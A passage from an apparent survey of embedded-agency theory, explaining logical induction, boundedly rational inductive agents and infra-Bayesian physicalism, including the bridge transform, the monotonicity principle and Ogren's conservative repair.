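An invented example with one sentence and two traders shows roughly what such a price represents. One trader thinks the sentence has probability 0.9 and buys 0.9 − p shares at price p. The other thinks it has probability 0.5, trades on three times the scale and buys 3(0.5 − p) shares. Together they buy 2.4 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.6, the average of their estimates weighted by the scale of their trades. At this price, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. If a proof of the sentence then appears, the first gains 12 cents and the second loses 12 cents. Traders that keep losing use up their budgets, so prices come to depend on the remaining traders.

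### Learning faster than deduction

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 50 cents forever, a trader could gain at least 10 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high. The limit prices P_∞ are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. In the limit, theorems have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and if φ implies ψ, the price of φ is no higher than the price of ψ.

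A simple program could eventually assign probability 1 to every theorem by starting every sentence at 0 and moving it to 1 when a proof appears. An algorithm Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. Logical inductors improve on these methods because their probabilities become accurate before the proofs appear.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once, and its running time grows enormously with the input. For each n, one can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor still assigns this sentence a probability close to 1 by day n, for all large enough n. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. The inductor's probabilities for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the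 output is 2" also come to sum to about 1, even while it can't tell which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

An embedded reasoner needs this ability because its world contains computations that run longer than it can, including some that never stop. If an efficient program lists computations that never halt, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth one halting within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The inductor similarly learns to expect no contradiction in Peano arithmetic among proofs of up to f(n) symbols. But the probability it assigns in the limit to Peano arithmetic being consistent, which covers proofs of any length, is strictly between 0 and 1.

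Sometimes there is no pattern to learn. A possible example is the sequence of sentences "the A(n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if no rule computed efficiently from n and the market's prices can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency of sevens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the nth sentence then converges to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell these shares and gain an average of 10 cents per share. The result for π is conditional because no proof is known that its digits are this hard to predict.

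More generally, among the sentences priced near 0.8, the share that are true converges to about 0.8, if it converges. It may not converge if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence when it comes up, but after a long block of true sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 0.5 so far will have been true. In this case the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences comes close to 0.5 infinitely often.

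### Sentences about the market's own prices

Because the market is a computable process, arithmetic can express statements about its prices, and a logical inductor learns to price these statements correctly. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, consider the statement that the day-n price of φ_n lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The day-n price of this statement is close to 1 if the price of φ_n is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the error in the statement's price shrink to zero as n grows. A logical inductor also comes to trust its future prices more than its present ones, which matters for an agent that rewrites itself.

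Knowledge of one's own beliefs invites the liar paradox. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents:

$$\chi_n\;\leftrightarrow\;\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<0.8$$

The sentence χ_n says that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. At 70 cents it would be true, so traders could make a sure gain by buying it, and at 90 cents it would be false, so they could make a sure gain by selling it. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. If traders could instead switch abruptly from buying below 80 cents to selling at 80 cents or more, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n converges to 80 cents as n grows. For large n, the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably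 tell which side it is on.

Unlike a reflective oracle, which randomizes its answers about liar-like programs, a logical inductor sets its prices deterministically. Whether the price of χ_n falls just below or just above 80 cents still looks random to any polynomial-time algorithm, so an embedded reasoner can have well-behaved beliefs about its own beliefs without a physical source of randomness.

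The remaining theorem connects logical induction to the prior AIXI uses. Add to the language a list of symbols b₁, b₂ and so on that the axioms don't mention, and read b_i as "the ith bit that the reasoner observes is a 1". The limit prices then assign a probability to every finite string of observations σ, and there is a constant C > 0 such that for every string

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

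where M is the universal semimeasure from the definition of Solomonoff induction. Measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the limit prices therefore never do worse than M by more than log(1/C) in total, however long the string is. The reverse is false, since no constant bounds P_∞ by a multiple of M. One reason is that logical inductors give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and M does not.

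In the limit, a reasoner that starts with ordinary computing power and proven theorems thus has beliefs at least as good, in this sense, as Solomonoff's. On any given day, though, it has only that day's prices and cannot tell how close they are to their limits.

### What the criterion leaves undetermined

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". All the guarantees hold for large enough n, but the theorems give no useful bound on how large n must be. The guarantees also concern whole sequences, so they don't determine what a reasoner should believe today about one particular digit of π.

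Taken alone, the logical induction criterion places no constraint on a reasoner's first million days. This is a more serious weakness than slow convergence, because every real agent has a finite life. A logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is replaced with zero, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from a single day's mistakes. The same is true for any finite number of days. A particular algorithm may behave well early on, but the definition doesn't require it to.

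Many different processes satisfy the criterion, even if one ignores how they behave over any finite stretch of time. The criterion determines the limit prices of theorems and refutable sentences, but if the axioms leave a sentence open, it requires only that the limit be strictly between 0 and 1, with a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity. The exact limit depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. Solomonoff's prior similarly depends on the choice of universal machine, and reflective AIXI on the choice of oracle.

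The algorithm is also extremely slow. For each set of prices it tries for 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2^100 (about 10^30) assignments of truth values. A better algorithm could not remove the problem entirely. If a logical inductor ran in polynomial time, an efficient trader could calculate the day's price for the liar-like sentence χ_n, see whether it was below 80 cents and so know whether χ_n was true. The trader would gain at least 20 cents on each share it bought or sold, and it could keep its possible losses bounded by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. It would then exploit the market, so a logical inductor must be harder to compute than the traders that cannot exploit it.

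Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is a program that a computable world can contain. It assigns probabilities to sentences that include statements about that world and about itself, but it can't be one of its own traders.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will need. The theorems guarantee that a logical inductor eventually learns every efficiently computable pattern, but they can't be used to predict what a particular machine will have learned by a given time.

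The philosopher Haim Gaifman's work suggests that as a reasoner sees more instances of a general law hold, its belief in the law should approach certainty. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approach a belief state that meets this condition, avoids unwarranted certainty and is at least weakly coherent. Logical induction gives up Gaifman's condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on what computable inductive logics cannot achieve.

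### The box that nobody opens

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, not even about which sentences to think about next. The obvious way to turn it into an agent is to have it choose the action with the highest expected reward according to conditional prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\mid\psi)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\wedge\psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)}$$

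with a cap of 1, since on early days the market may not yet have learned that "φ and ψ" should cost no more than ψ.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Every day an agent can take either a five-dollar note or a closed box, and the box always contains ten dollars. Today "the agent takes the box" costs 1 cent, and "the agent takes the box and finds ten dollars" costs 0.2 cents. The conditional price of finding ten dollars is therefore 0.2. If the agent is sure that a box without ten dollars is empty, it values the box at $2 and takes the note.

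A trader that correctly bets that the box is not empty could buy 100 shares of the longer sentence for a total of 20 cents and sell 20 shares of the shorter one for the same total. If the agent took the box, this trader would gain $80. But the agent takes the note, so all 120 shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. A trader that bets on an empty box makes the opposite trades and loses nothing. Neither trader gains at the other's expense, so nothing moves the conditional price towards the truth. The prices of both sentences can fall every day while their ratio stays at 0.2. The agent is in the same position as the swimmer who never leaves the island, although it has no false belief about anything that happens.

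If the price of taking the box reaches exactly zero, the definition sets every price conditional on taking it to 1. Under that condition, the box is certain to contain ten dollars and also certain to be empty. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this convention because it makes their theorems easier to state, and they note that anything follows from a contradiction. They also prove that prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. This doesn't help the agent, because once deduction has established that it took the note, adding "the agent takes the box" makes the axioms inconsistent.

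### Bounded inductive rationality

The agent would learn what is in the box if it sometimes opened the box. Oesterheld and colleagues make such tests part of the definition of rationality. Their agents face an endless series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. At step t the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get as e_t, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't use the rewards that untaken options would have given, so it needs no conditional probabilities for actions the agent doesn't take.

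A hypothesis is any rule that recommends an option at each step and promises a reward for it. The set of hypotheses might contain every rule that a program can compute within a certain time. Like a trader, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world. It might recommend the box and promise ten dollars without describing who fills the box.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

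$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;0$$

It must also have good reason to reject a hypothesis, where rejecting means giving an estimate lower than the hypothesis promises. For each hypothesis h there is a set M of steps at which the agent tests h by doing what h recommends. The hypothesis's record up to step T is

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

where h_t is the promised reward. If the agent rejects h infinitely often, the record at those steps must fall to minus infinity. The agent therefore has to test any hypothesis it keeps rejecting, and may go on rejecting it only if it keeps breaking its promises.

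With ten dollars scaled to a reward of 1, the hypothesis "take the box and get 1" always keeps its promise, so its record is 0 on any set of tests. It is also 0 if the agent never tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some step on its estimate must be at least 1. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must actually earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the box almost every time. (This applies the definition to the invented example above.)

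Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the criterion with bets on π. At step t, the agent can take a sure reward x_t or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π. An omniscient Bayesian would compute the digit, but that doesn't help an agent that can't. One hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises x_t. Its promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, tests of this hypothesis pay 1/2 on average and its record rises without limit, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. To earn the larger of the two amounts on average, the agent has to bet when x_t is below 1/2 and take the sure reward when x_t is above 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

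The criterion also handles the offer that led to a contradiction under omniscience. Option a₁ pays 1 only if the agent chooses a₀, so the agent gets nothing whenever it takes a₁. Option a₀ pays 1/2, so a hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises 1/2 is always right. The agent must therefore earn at least 1/2 on average, and it learns to take a₀. When it does, a₁ "would have paid" 1, but any hypothesis that promises 1 for taking a₁ fails when tested, because the agent then takes a₁ and gets nothing.

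Agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion, and Oesterheld and colleagues derive several guarantees from it. If some option guarantees a given reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much. It also learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their average payoff. When two such agents play a game, they can converge to any correlated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may settle on cooperation, even though each cares only about the current round.

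That last result is of limited help in predicting what rational agents will do. If the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, some possible patterns give both players 3, and others give both barely more than 1. The criterion doesn't select among these patterns, and the outcome depends on how the two agents happen to choose and time their tests.

The theory shares some limits with logical induction. A rational agent's odds on the digits of π must converge to even odds but need not start there. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give the right odds on a single conjecture or the best use of ten hours on a particular computer. The theory also assumes that the agent survives every test, since another decision problem always follows.

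The agent's choices may affect which problems it faces later, but the criterion covers only the reward for the current problem. Nothing in the definition leads the agent to accept a slightly smaller reward now in exchange for much better options later. AIXI's formula, by contrast, accounts for such trade-offs at every step.

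## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: asking which computations the universe runs

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that explains what it means for an agent to be located in a world. Neither logical induction nor the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents explains this. Each hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory describes a whole universe without reference to any observer. A mathematical operation then derives which computations that universe runs, and the agent looks for its own program among them.

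In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains the motive with an example. Someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. AIXI can state this hypothesis almost as briefly as ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a short condition on its percepts. The same condition is enormously complicated when stated in terms of particles and fields, because it has to pick out one camera. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis, but AIXI has no comparable reason to.

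Translating physics into percepts may add only a fixed number of bits to AIXI's hypotheses, and therefore a limited number of extra mistakes in prediction. Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits can do far more harm once an agent has to act. For example, an agent that must guess an n-bit password may need 2ⁿ attempts, although the password adds only about n bits to the description of its world.

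### Sets of distributions

An agent smaller than its world cannot assign probability to an exact description of it. Infra-Bayesianism, the earlier theory that Kosoy and Appel build on, therefore lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The set leaves open whatever the hypothesis does not cover, a kind of uncertainty that economists call Knightian. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

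Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days are always 1, and the bits on odd days follow no rule that the agent can describe. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. Kosoy points out that if only a third of them are 1, the agent may fail to learn even the simple rule for the even days, because a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits can gain weight by predicting the odd bits better. (Joint AIXI failed similarly with the two buttons.) An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 1. If the truth lies anywhere in this set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst case over the set. Averaging over the set would produce a single distribution and lose this guarantee.

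Physicalism uses losses instead of rewards, and it also allows probabilities that sum to less than 1. A *contribution* θ on a finite set X gives each element a non-negative weight, with a total of at most 1. A belief is a closed, convex set Θ of contributions that also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. Its expected loss is

$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)\,L(x)$$

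and the agent tries to make this maximum small.

The missing probability matters when the agent supposes that something is true. The agent then keeps only the contributions in Θ that give zero weight to everything incompatible with the supposition, and it does not rescale them to sum to 1. If a distribution gave the supposition a probability of 0.3, the part that remains sums to 0.3.

### Computational facts and physical states

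Each hypothesis in the theory is a belief about pairs (y, x). Here y is a *computational universe*, a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. Only one list is correct, but a reasoner with limited time does not know which. In some lists the program that computes 7 × 9 outputs 63, and in others it outputs 16. x is a state of the physical universe, typically its whole history. Γ is the set of all lists, and Φ is the set of all physical states. Kosoy and Appel take both sets to be finite.

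Every list also gives an output for programs that never halt. This is harmless because nothing that happens in the physical universe could contradict that output. The set Φ may differ between hypotheses, so one can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls.

A hypothesis can connect the two kinds of fact, for example by holding that a calculator displays the output of the program that multiplies 7 by 9. A display of 63 is then compatible only with lists in which 7 × 9 is 63. Let α be the set of lists, or computational universes, compatible with the physical state. If all the lists in α agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. Otherwise, nothing physical fully depends on the output.

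The *bridge transform* derives α from the hypothesis. It takes a belief Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions. It gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α, and it passes the following test for every function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in each triple, and leave α and x as they are. Delete every triple in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then drop α from the rest. The result must be a contribution that Θ contains. In symbols,

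$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\big[\chi_{\,y\in\alpha}\,(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\big]\in\Theta\quad\text{for all } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

where the starred map performs the replacement, χ the deletion and pr the dropping of α. The test expresses a simple idea. If the physical state is compatible with every list in α, one should be able to exchange one list in α for another and still have something that the hypothesis allows.

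### One program and one bit

The smallest case has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one physical bit. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. (Kosoy and Appel treat this case in general terms; the steps below apply their definition.)

Suppose first that the hypothesis ties the bit to the output, so that it allows only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) represents the case where the output and the bit are both 0 but the universe does not run the program. If s turns every output into 1, this triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, 0), which is not deleted because 1 is in {0, 1}. Dropping α leaves the pair (1, 0), an output of 1 with a bit of 0, which the hypothesis forbids, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because the same s turns it into (1, {0}, 0), which the test deletes. Only triples in which α has a single member pass, so the universe runs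 the program.

Now suppose the bit is a fair coin flip whatever the program outputs. The contribution puts weight 1/2 on (0, {0, 1}, 0) and 1/2 on (0, {0, 1}, 1). Changing the output to 1 leaves the bit fair, which the hypothesis allows. The contribution passes, and under it the universe does not run the program.

In an intermediate case, the bit might be 1 with probability 0.2 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.9 if the output is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on the bit 1 and by 0.1 on the bit 0, or 0.3 in all. Kosoy and Appel prove that the maximum probability the transform allows for "the program does not run" equals this overlap, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

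Uncertainty about how the bit depends on the output can hide the connection between them. Suppose the bit equals the output under one hypothesis and is the opposite under another. The universe runs the program under both. But in an equal mixture of the two, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output is, so the transform no longer detects the program. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis in the agent's prior separately and mix the results afterwards.

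### What goes wrong with a single distribution

A Bayesian would replace the Knightian uncertainty about the output with a probability, say 1/2 for each value. Let the bit again be an independent coin flip, and let m be the weight that a contribution gives to α = {0, 1}, the case in which the program does not run. Let m₀ and m₁ be the weights it gives to α = {0} and α = {1}. Changing every output to 1 leaves a total weight of m + m₁ on the output 1. The hypothesis gives this output a probability of only 1/2, so m + m₁ can be at most 1/2. Changing every output to 0 shows that m + m₀ can also be at most 1/2. Adding the two gives

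$$2m+m_0+m_1\le 1$$

If the weights sum to 1, m must be zero. The program counts as running even though the bit has nothing to do with it, and the same argument works for any other probabilities of the two outputs. (Contributions with a smaller total can still leave some weight on the program not running, so the failure is not quite complete.)

The transform depends on what would happen if the output were different, and a reasoner who assigns each output a definite probability has already limited the answer. This is clearest when the reasoner is certain. If a hypothesis gives probability 1 to 2 + 2 = 4, every list it allows has the same answer for the sum, so the universe counts as running the calculation everywhere and always.

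Oddly, this means that which computations run seems to vary with what the agent knows, because any mathematical fact that a hypothesis includes counts as a fact on which the physical world depends. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this dependence may be less subjective than it looks, because an agent that has learned a fact is itself part of the universe, and its memory now records the fact. They leave a formal treatment for later work.

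Certainty about its own action would harm an agent more directly. Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar note, with a loss of 0.75, and a ten-dollar note, with a loss of 0.5. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its own output, supposing that it takes the five leaves a distribution with a total of 1 and an expected loss of 0.75. Supposing that it takes the ten gives an expected loss of 0.5, so it takes the ten. The calculation requires no division by zero. If the agent's belief is instead a single distribution in which it certainly takes the ten, supposing that it takes the five leaves a total of 0. The expected loss is then also 0, which is lower than 0.5, so the agent takes the five. (This example applies the definitions; Kosoy makes the general point that a single distribution makes impossible choices look perfect.) A physicalist agent must therefore have Knightian uncertainty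 about its own choices, whereas Self-AIXI decides by predicting them.

### Looking for one's own program

An agent's program G takes a history as input and returns an action. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that G, given a history that ends in a red room, returns "raise the left hand", and then supposes that it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical universe differs between the two cases, then by the definition above the universe runs G on this input, and so, according to the hypothesis, the agent will see a red room.

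This removes the need for a privileged input and output channel. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't contain AIXI's rule for reading percepts or its slot for actions. It describes the robot's camera, motors and computer as ordinary matter, and the bridge transform finds whatever in that matter depends on G. The towel is no longer a problem either, because a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when one camera goes dark has to describe that camera in physical terms.

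The agent doesn't take its own existence for granted. In a universe where nothing depends on G, the agent does not exist, and none of its choices affect the loss there. Such a hypothesis has no influence on what it does. A theory that explains how the agent came to exist, as evolution does for humans, can gain influence for that reason, while a dualist agent has nothing to explain. (How many copies of the agent a universe contains makes no difference to whether it runs G.)

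The agent must know its own source code. A program can do this with quining, a standard technique that lets it reproduce its own text without reading it from outside.

Kosoy and Appel also compare their theory with the dualist one in universes that consist of an agent and an environment joined only by actions and percepts. In such a universe, both theories assign each policy the same expected loss. They can disagree if the environment simulates the agent in situations that never arise, as a device that predicts the agent's choices might, because a selfish physicalist agent counts such a simulation as something it experiences.

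### Caring about computations

AIXI receives its reward as a percept, whereas a physicalist agent's loss is a function L(y, α) of what programs output and which of them the universe runs. The loss does not depend directly on the physical state x, because each hypothesis may describe physical states in its own terms. A loss defined on x would need a bridge rule, such as one for recognizing paperclips among quantum fields, and the theory is meant to remove such rules.

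An agent that wants paperclips must therefore want the universe to run the computations of some model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined. An agent that wants pleasant experiences wants the universe to run the agent's own program on inputs that describe, in Kosoy's example, a nice bath and tasty food. Either agent can care about things it never observes.

As a consequence, simulated paperclips count exactly as much as real ones. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, described a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that no physicalist loss function could distinguish the two. She regards this as a commitment of the theory and says one can find it either objectionable or liberating. She has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly because it treats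 a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about mathematics.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that G's outputs are the ones π prescribes. Let C^π be the set of pairs (y, α) that fit this supposition. The policy's loss is then

$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

where θ ranges over the contributions in the transformed prior that give no weight outside C^π. (Kosoy and Appel apply the supposition only to histories that the agent reached through its own earlier choices, so that it can trust its memory.)

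Since the supposition concerns a program, it holds wherever the universe runs that program on the same input. Exact twins in a prisoner's dilemma therefore cooperate, because each compares 3 for both cooperating with 1 for both defecting. Philosophers call this functional decision theory. It needs no estimate of how likely the twin is to match, unlike the evidential reasoning of Meulemans and colleagues' agents, but the argument covers only twins that run the same program. (The result for twins follows from the definition of C^π.)

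Kosoy and Appel also define a score for agents, as Legg and Hutter did for dualist ones. The score of G is −log q, where q is the probability that a policy drawn at random from some reference distribution has a loss no higher than that of the policy G carries out. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if only one policy in 1,024 does at least as well. A finite program cannot have an infinite score, so there is no obvious physicalist AIXI at the top of the scale. Kosoy and Appel expect that a version with infinite lifetimes would allow agents with arbitrarily high scores.

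### The monotonicity principle

In the case of the independent bit, the transform allows a contribution under which the program does not run, but it also allows one under which it does. The second contribution puts weight 1/2 on each of the triples (0, {0}, 0) and (0, {0}, 1). It passes the test because any s that changes the output to 1 makes the test delete both triples, and any s that leaves the output at 0 gives something the hypothesis allows.

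In every case, a contribution that passes the test still passes when some of its sets α are made smaller, as long as they still contain y. The test then deletes at least as many triples as before, so what remains is the same or smaller, and Θ includes every contribution smaller than its members. A smaller α means that the physical state fixes more outputs and that more computations run. A hypothesis can therefore establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't.

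Combined with worst-case choice, this restricts what the agent can care about. Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain, and the agent can unplug it. Let the loss be 1 if the simulation runs and 0 if it does not. Leaving the computer on gives a loss of 1. Unplugging it also gives a loss of 1, because the simulation might still be running unnoticed somewhere, and the worst case assumes that it is. The agent therefore has no reason to unplug the computer. If the simulated person is happy, and the loss is 0 when the simulation runs and 1 when it does not, leaving the computer on gives 0 and unplugging it gives 1, so the agent leaves it on.

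A physicalist agent can want computations to run but cannot effectively want them not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, because the loss must never rise when more computations run. Any other loss function leads to the same decisions as some function that obeys the principle.

Kosoy told AXRP that the monotonicity principle is "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". For a monotonic agent, no world is worse than nothing, and the destruction of everything it cares about is always the worst outcome. Most people, by contrast, can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it did not exist. The principle also implies that adding a second world that never interacts with the first cannot make matters worse, whatever happens there. If the agent cares only about its own experience of a red room and of a green room,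 it must rank seeing both at least as high as seeing only one, and seeing only one at least as high as seeing neither.

The restriction follows because Kosoy and Appel want the conclusions an agent draws from a coarse description of the world to hold under a finer one. A description in terms of tennis balls may leave out programs that depend on the arrangement of atoms, and a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller still. An agent may therefore find more computations whenever it moves to a finer description. If it could rule out a computation on the basis of a coarse description, it would sometimes have to reverse that conclusion.

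### Four replies and a repair

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses and ranked them by plausibility. The most plausible, in their view, is that ideal physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not ideal physicalists. Human ancestors did not need to be, and people took centuries to stop treating their own minds as special. This explains the clash, but it also means that the theory does not describe what an agent with human values should ideally do.

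The next possibility in their ranking is that the formalism itself is mistaken. Their third response is that an agent that has never died can't be certain that death ends its experiences, so a preference for death over torture might reflect an expectation of something afterwards. This explains the preference by a prediction, but many people who hold the preference would say that they expect nothing after death. The last response is to accept the principle with all its consequences.

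They also offered the practical defence that an AI system using a monotonic version of a human user's loss function would arguably make close to the best choices in all likely situations. It would go wrong when the only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, and by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. Such mistakes may be rare, but they would happen in the situations where they would do the most harm. Kosoy and Appel say that the question needs more careful analysis.

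About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that her thinking had moved on somewhat, but that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. The theory remained her best guess about how an agent inside the universe should reason. One variant she has described treats the human user as a privileged observer, while the AI system still sees itself as an ordinary part of the universe. The loss can then depend on the user's actions and observations without having to be monotonic, but the hypotheses again need a bridge rule, this time to locate the user.

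In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) presents a repair called the conservative bridge transform, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics. It starts from the contributions in Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible, and keeps only these and whatever is required to build a consistent belief from them. In effect, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must run. For the independent coin flip, the result is that the universe does not run the program. With this transform, the agent in the example above could unplug the computer and count the pain as ended.

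The repaired version lacks a property that helped motivate the original, which is that making a hypothesis more specific never adds possibilities to the transform's result. Ogren's counterexample has a physical universe with only one possible state and a program whose output is 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program certainly does not run. If it adopts the more specific hypothesis that the output is 1, it concludes that the program does run. Learning a purely mathematical fact has led it to believe something about the physical universe that it had ruled out.

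Kosoy thinks the old principle still contains some truth about evidence. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one is not, since the program might be running where the agent has not looked. The conservative transform lets an agent prefer that a computation not happen, but the agent's confidence that it has prevented the computation therefore rests partly on an assumption that no observation can confirm.

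### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy and Appel did not prove in their original work that a physicalist agent learns to do well. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said some simple results should be possible to prove. For example, if the agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that adds almost nothing to its loss, its loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start.

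Some experiments can be fatal, like the island agent's jump into the water. Kosoy uses the word "trap" for a situation in which a mistake is irreversible, and in a later proposal she concludes that traps make it impossible in general to learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true. An agent may have to try an action to find out whether it is safe, but if it tries every action, it will fall into a trap in some universe.

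By contrast, if we ignore the side effects of computing, a wrong guess about a program's output does no lasting damage, and the agent can check it by running the program. Kosoy therefore defines learning as learning about mathematics. The agent keeps a fixed prior about the physical universe, and as it gradually finds out what programs output, it gets better at working out which plan is best according to that prior.

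Her proposed agent has three parts. The Simulator is a computer that runs whatever programs it receives. The Learner spends a training phase of τ steps sending programs to the Simulator and reading the results, then writes a program for the Controller, which runs it and interacts with the outside world. The Learner receives no observations from outside during training, so everything it learns then is mathematical.

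The Learner follows a rule μ that prescribes what to do for each length of training. In simplified form, μ succeeds at learning a mathematical hypothesis Θ if

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\ell_\tau(\mu)-\min_{\pi}\ell_\tau(\pi)\Big)\;\le\;\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\sum_{\tau<N}p_\tau$$

Here ℓ_τ(μ) is the agent's worst-case expected loss when training lasts τ steps, and ℓ_τ(π) is the loss if the Learner switches to the policy π for that length of training only. The number p_τ is roughly the probability that the universe contains an agent that has followed μ up to that point, so the standard is strict even in universes where the agent is unlikely to exist. The error ε must shrink to zero as N grows, so on average over training lengths the Learner must come close to the best it could have done with the same amount of computing. Kosoy allows ε to depend on how complicated Θ is and how hard it is to test.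 She does not require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt.

The condition doesn't require the physical prior to be good, so an agent could meet it and still walk into a trap that its prior gave too little weight. AIXI has the same weakness, and if traps rule out learning about physics in general, no definition could remove it. But this weakness makes the choice of prior more important, and Kosoy and Appel left the natural candidate, a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, for later work to define.

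Ignoring side effects is harder to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Physicalist agents care about which computations run and do not distinguish a simulated person from a real one. Yet the learning condition does not count whatever the Simulator runs during training, even if it simulates somebody in pain. Kosoy argues that an agent that worried about every calculation could not experiment freely enough to learn, which is a good reason for a theory of learning. She also appeals to a principle of fairness from decision theory, that one should judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reaches them. This reason seems weaker here, because by the theory's own standards a computation inside the agent is as real as any other.

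### Infra-Bayesian learning since 2024

Now that monotonicity has been dealt with, Ogren considers the missing connection to learning theory the largest gap in physicalism. Infra-Bayesian learning theory has advanced, but mostly in the much simpler setting of bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward that depends on its choice. The agent's regret is the reward it loses by not knowing the best option from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces the probability distribution behind each option with a set of distributions and proves upper and lower bounds on regret. In one special case the bound grows as D²√N, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the dimension of the problem and N is the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero as N grows. The general method is not always the best, since earlier work had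 achieved D√N for that case.

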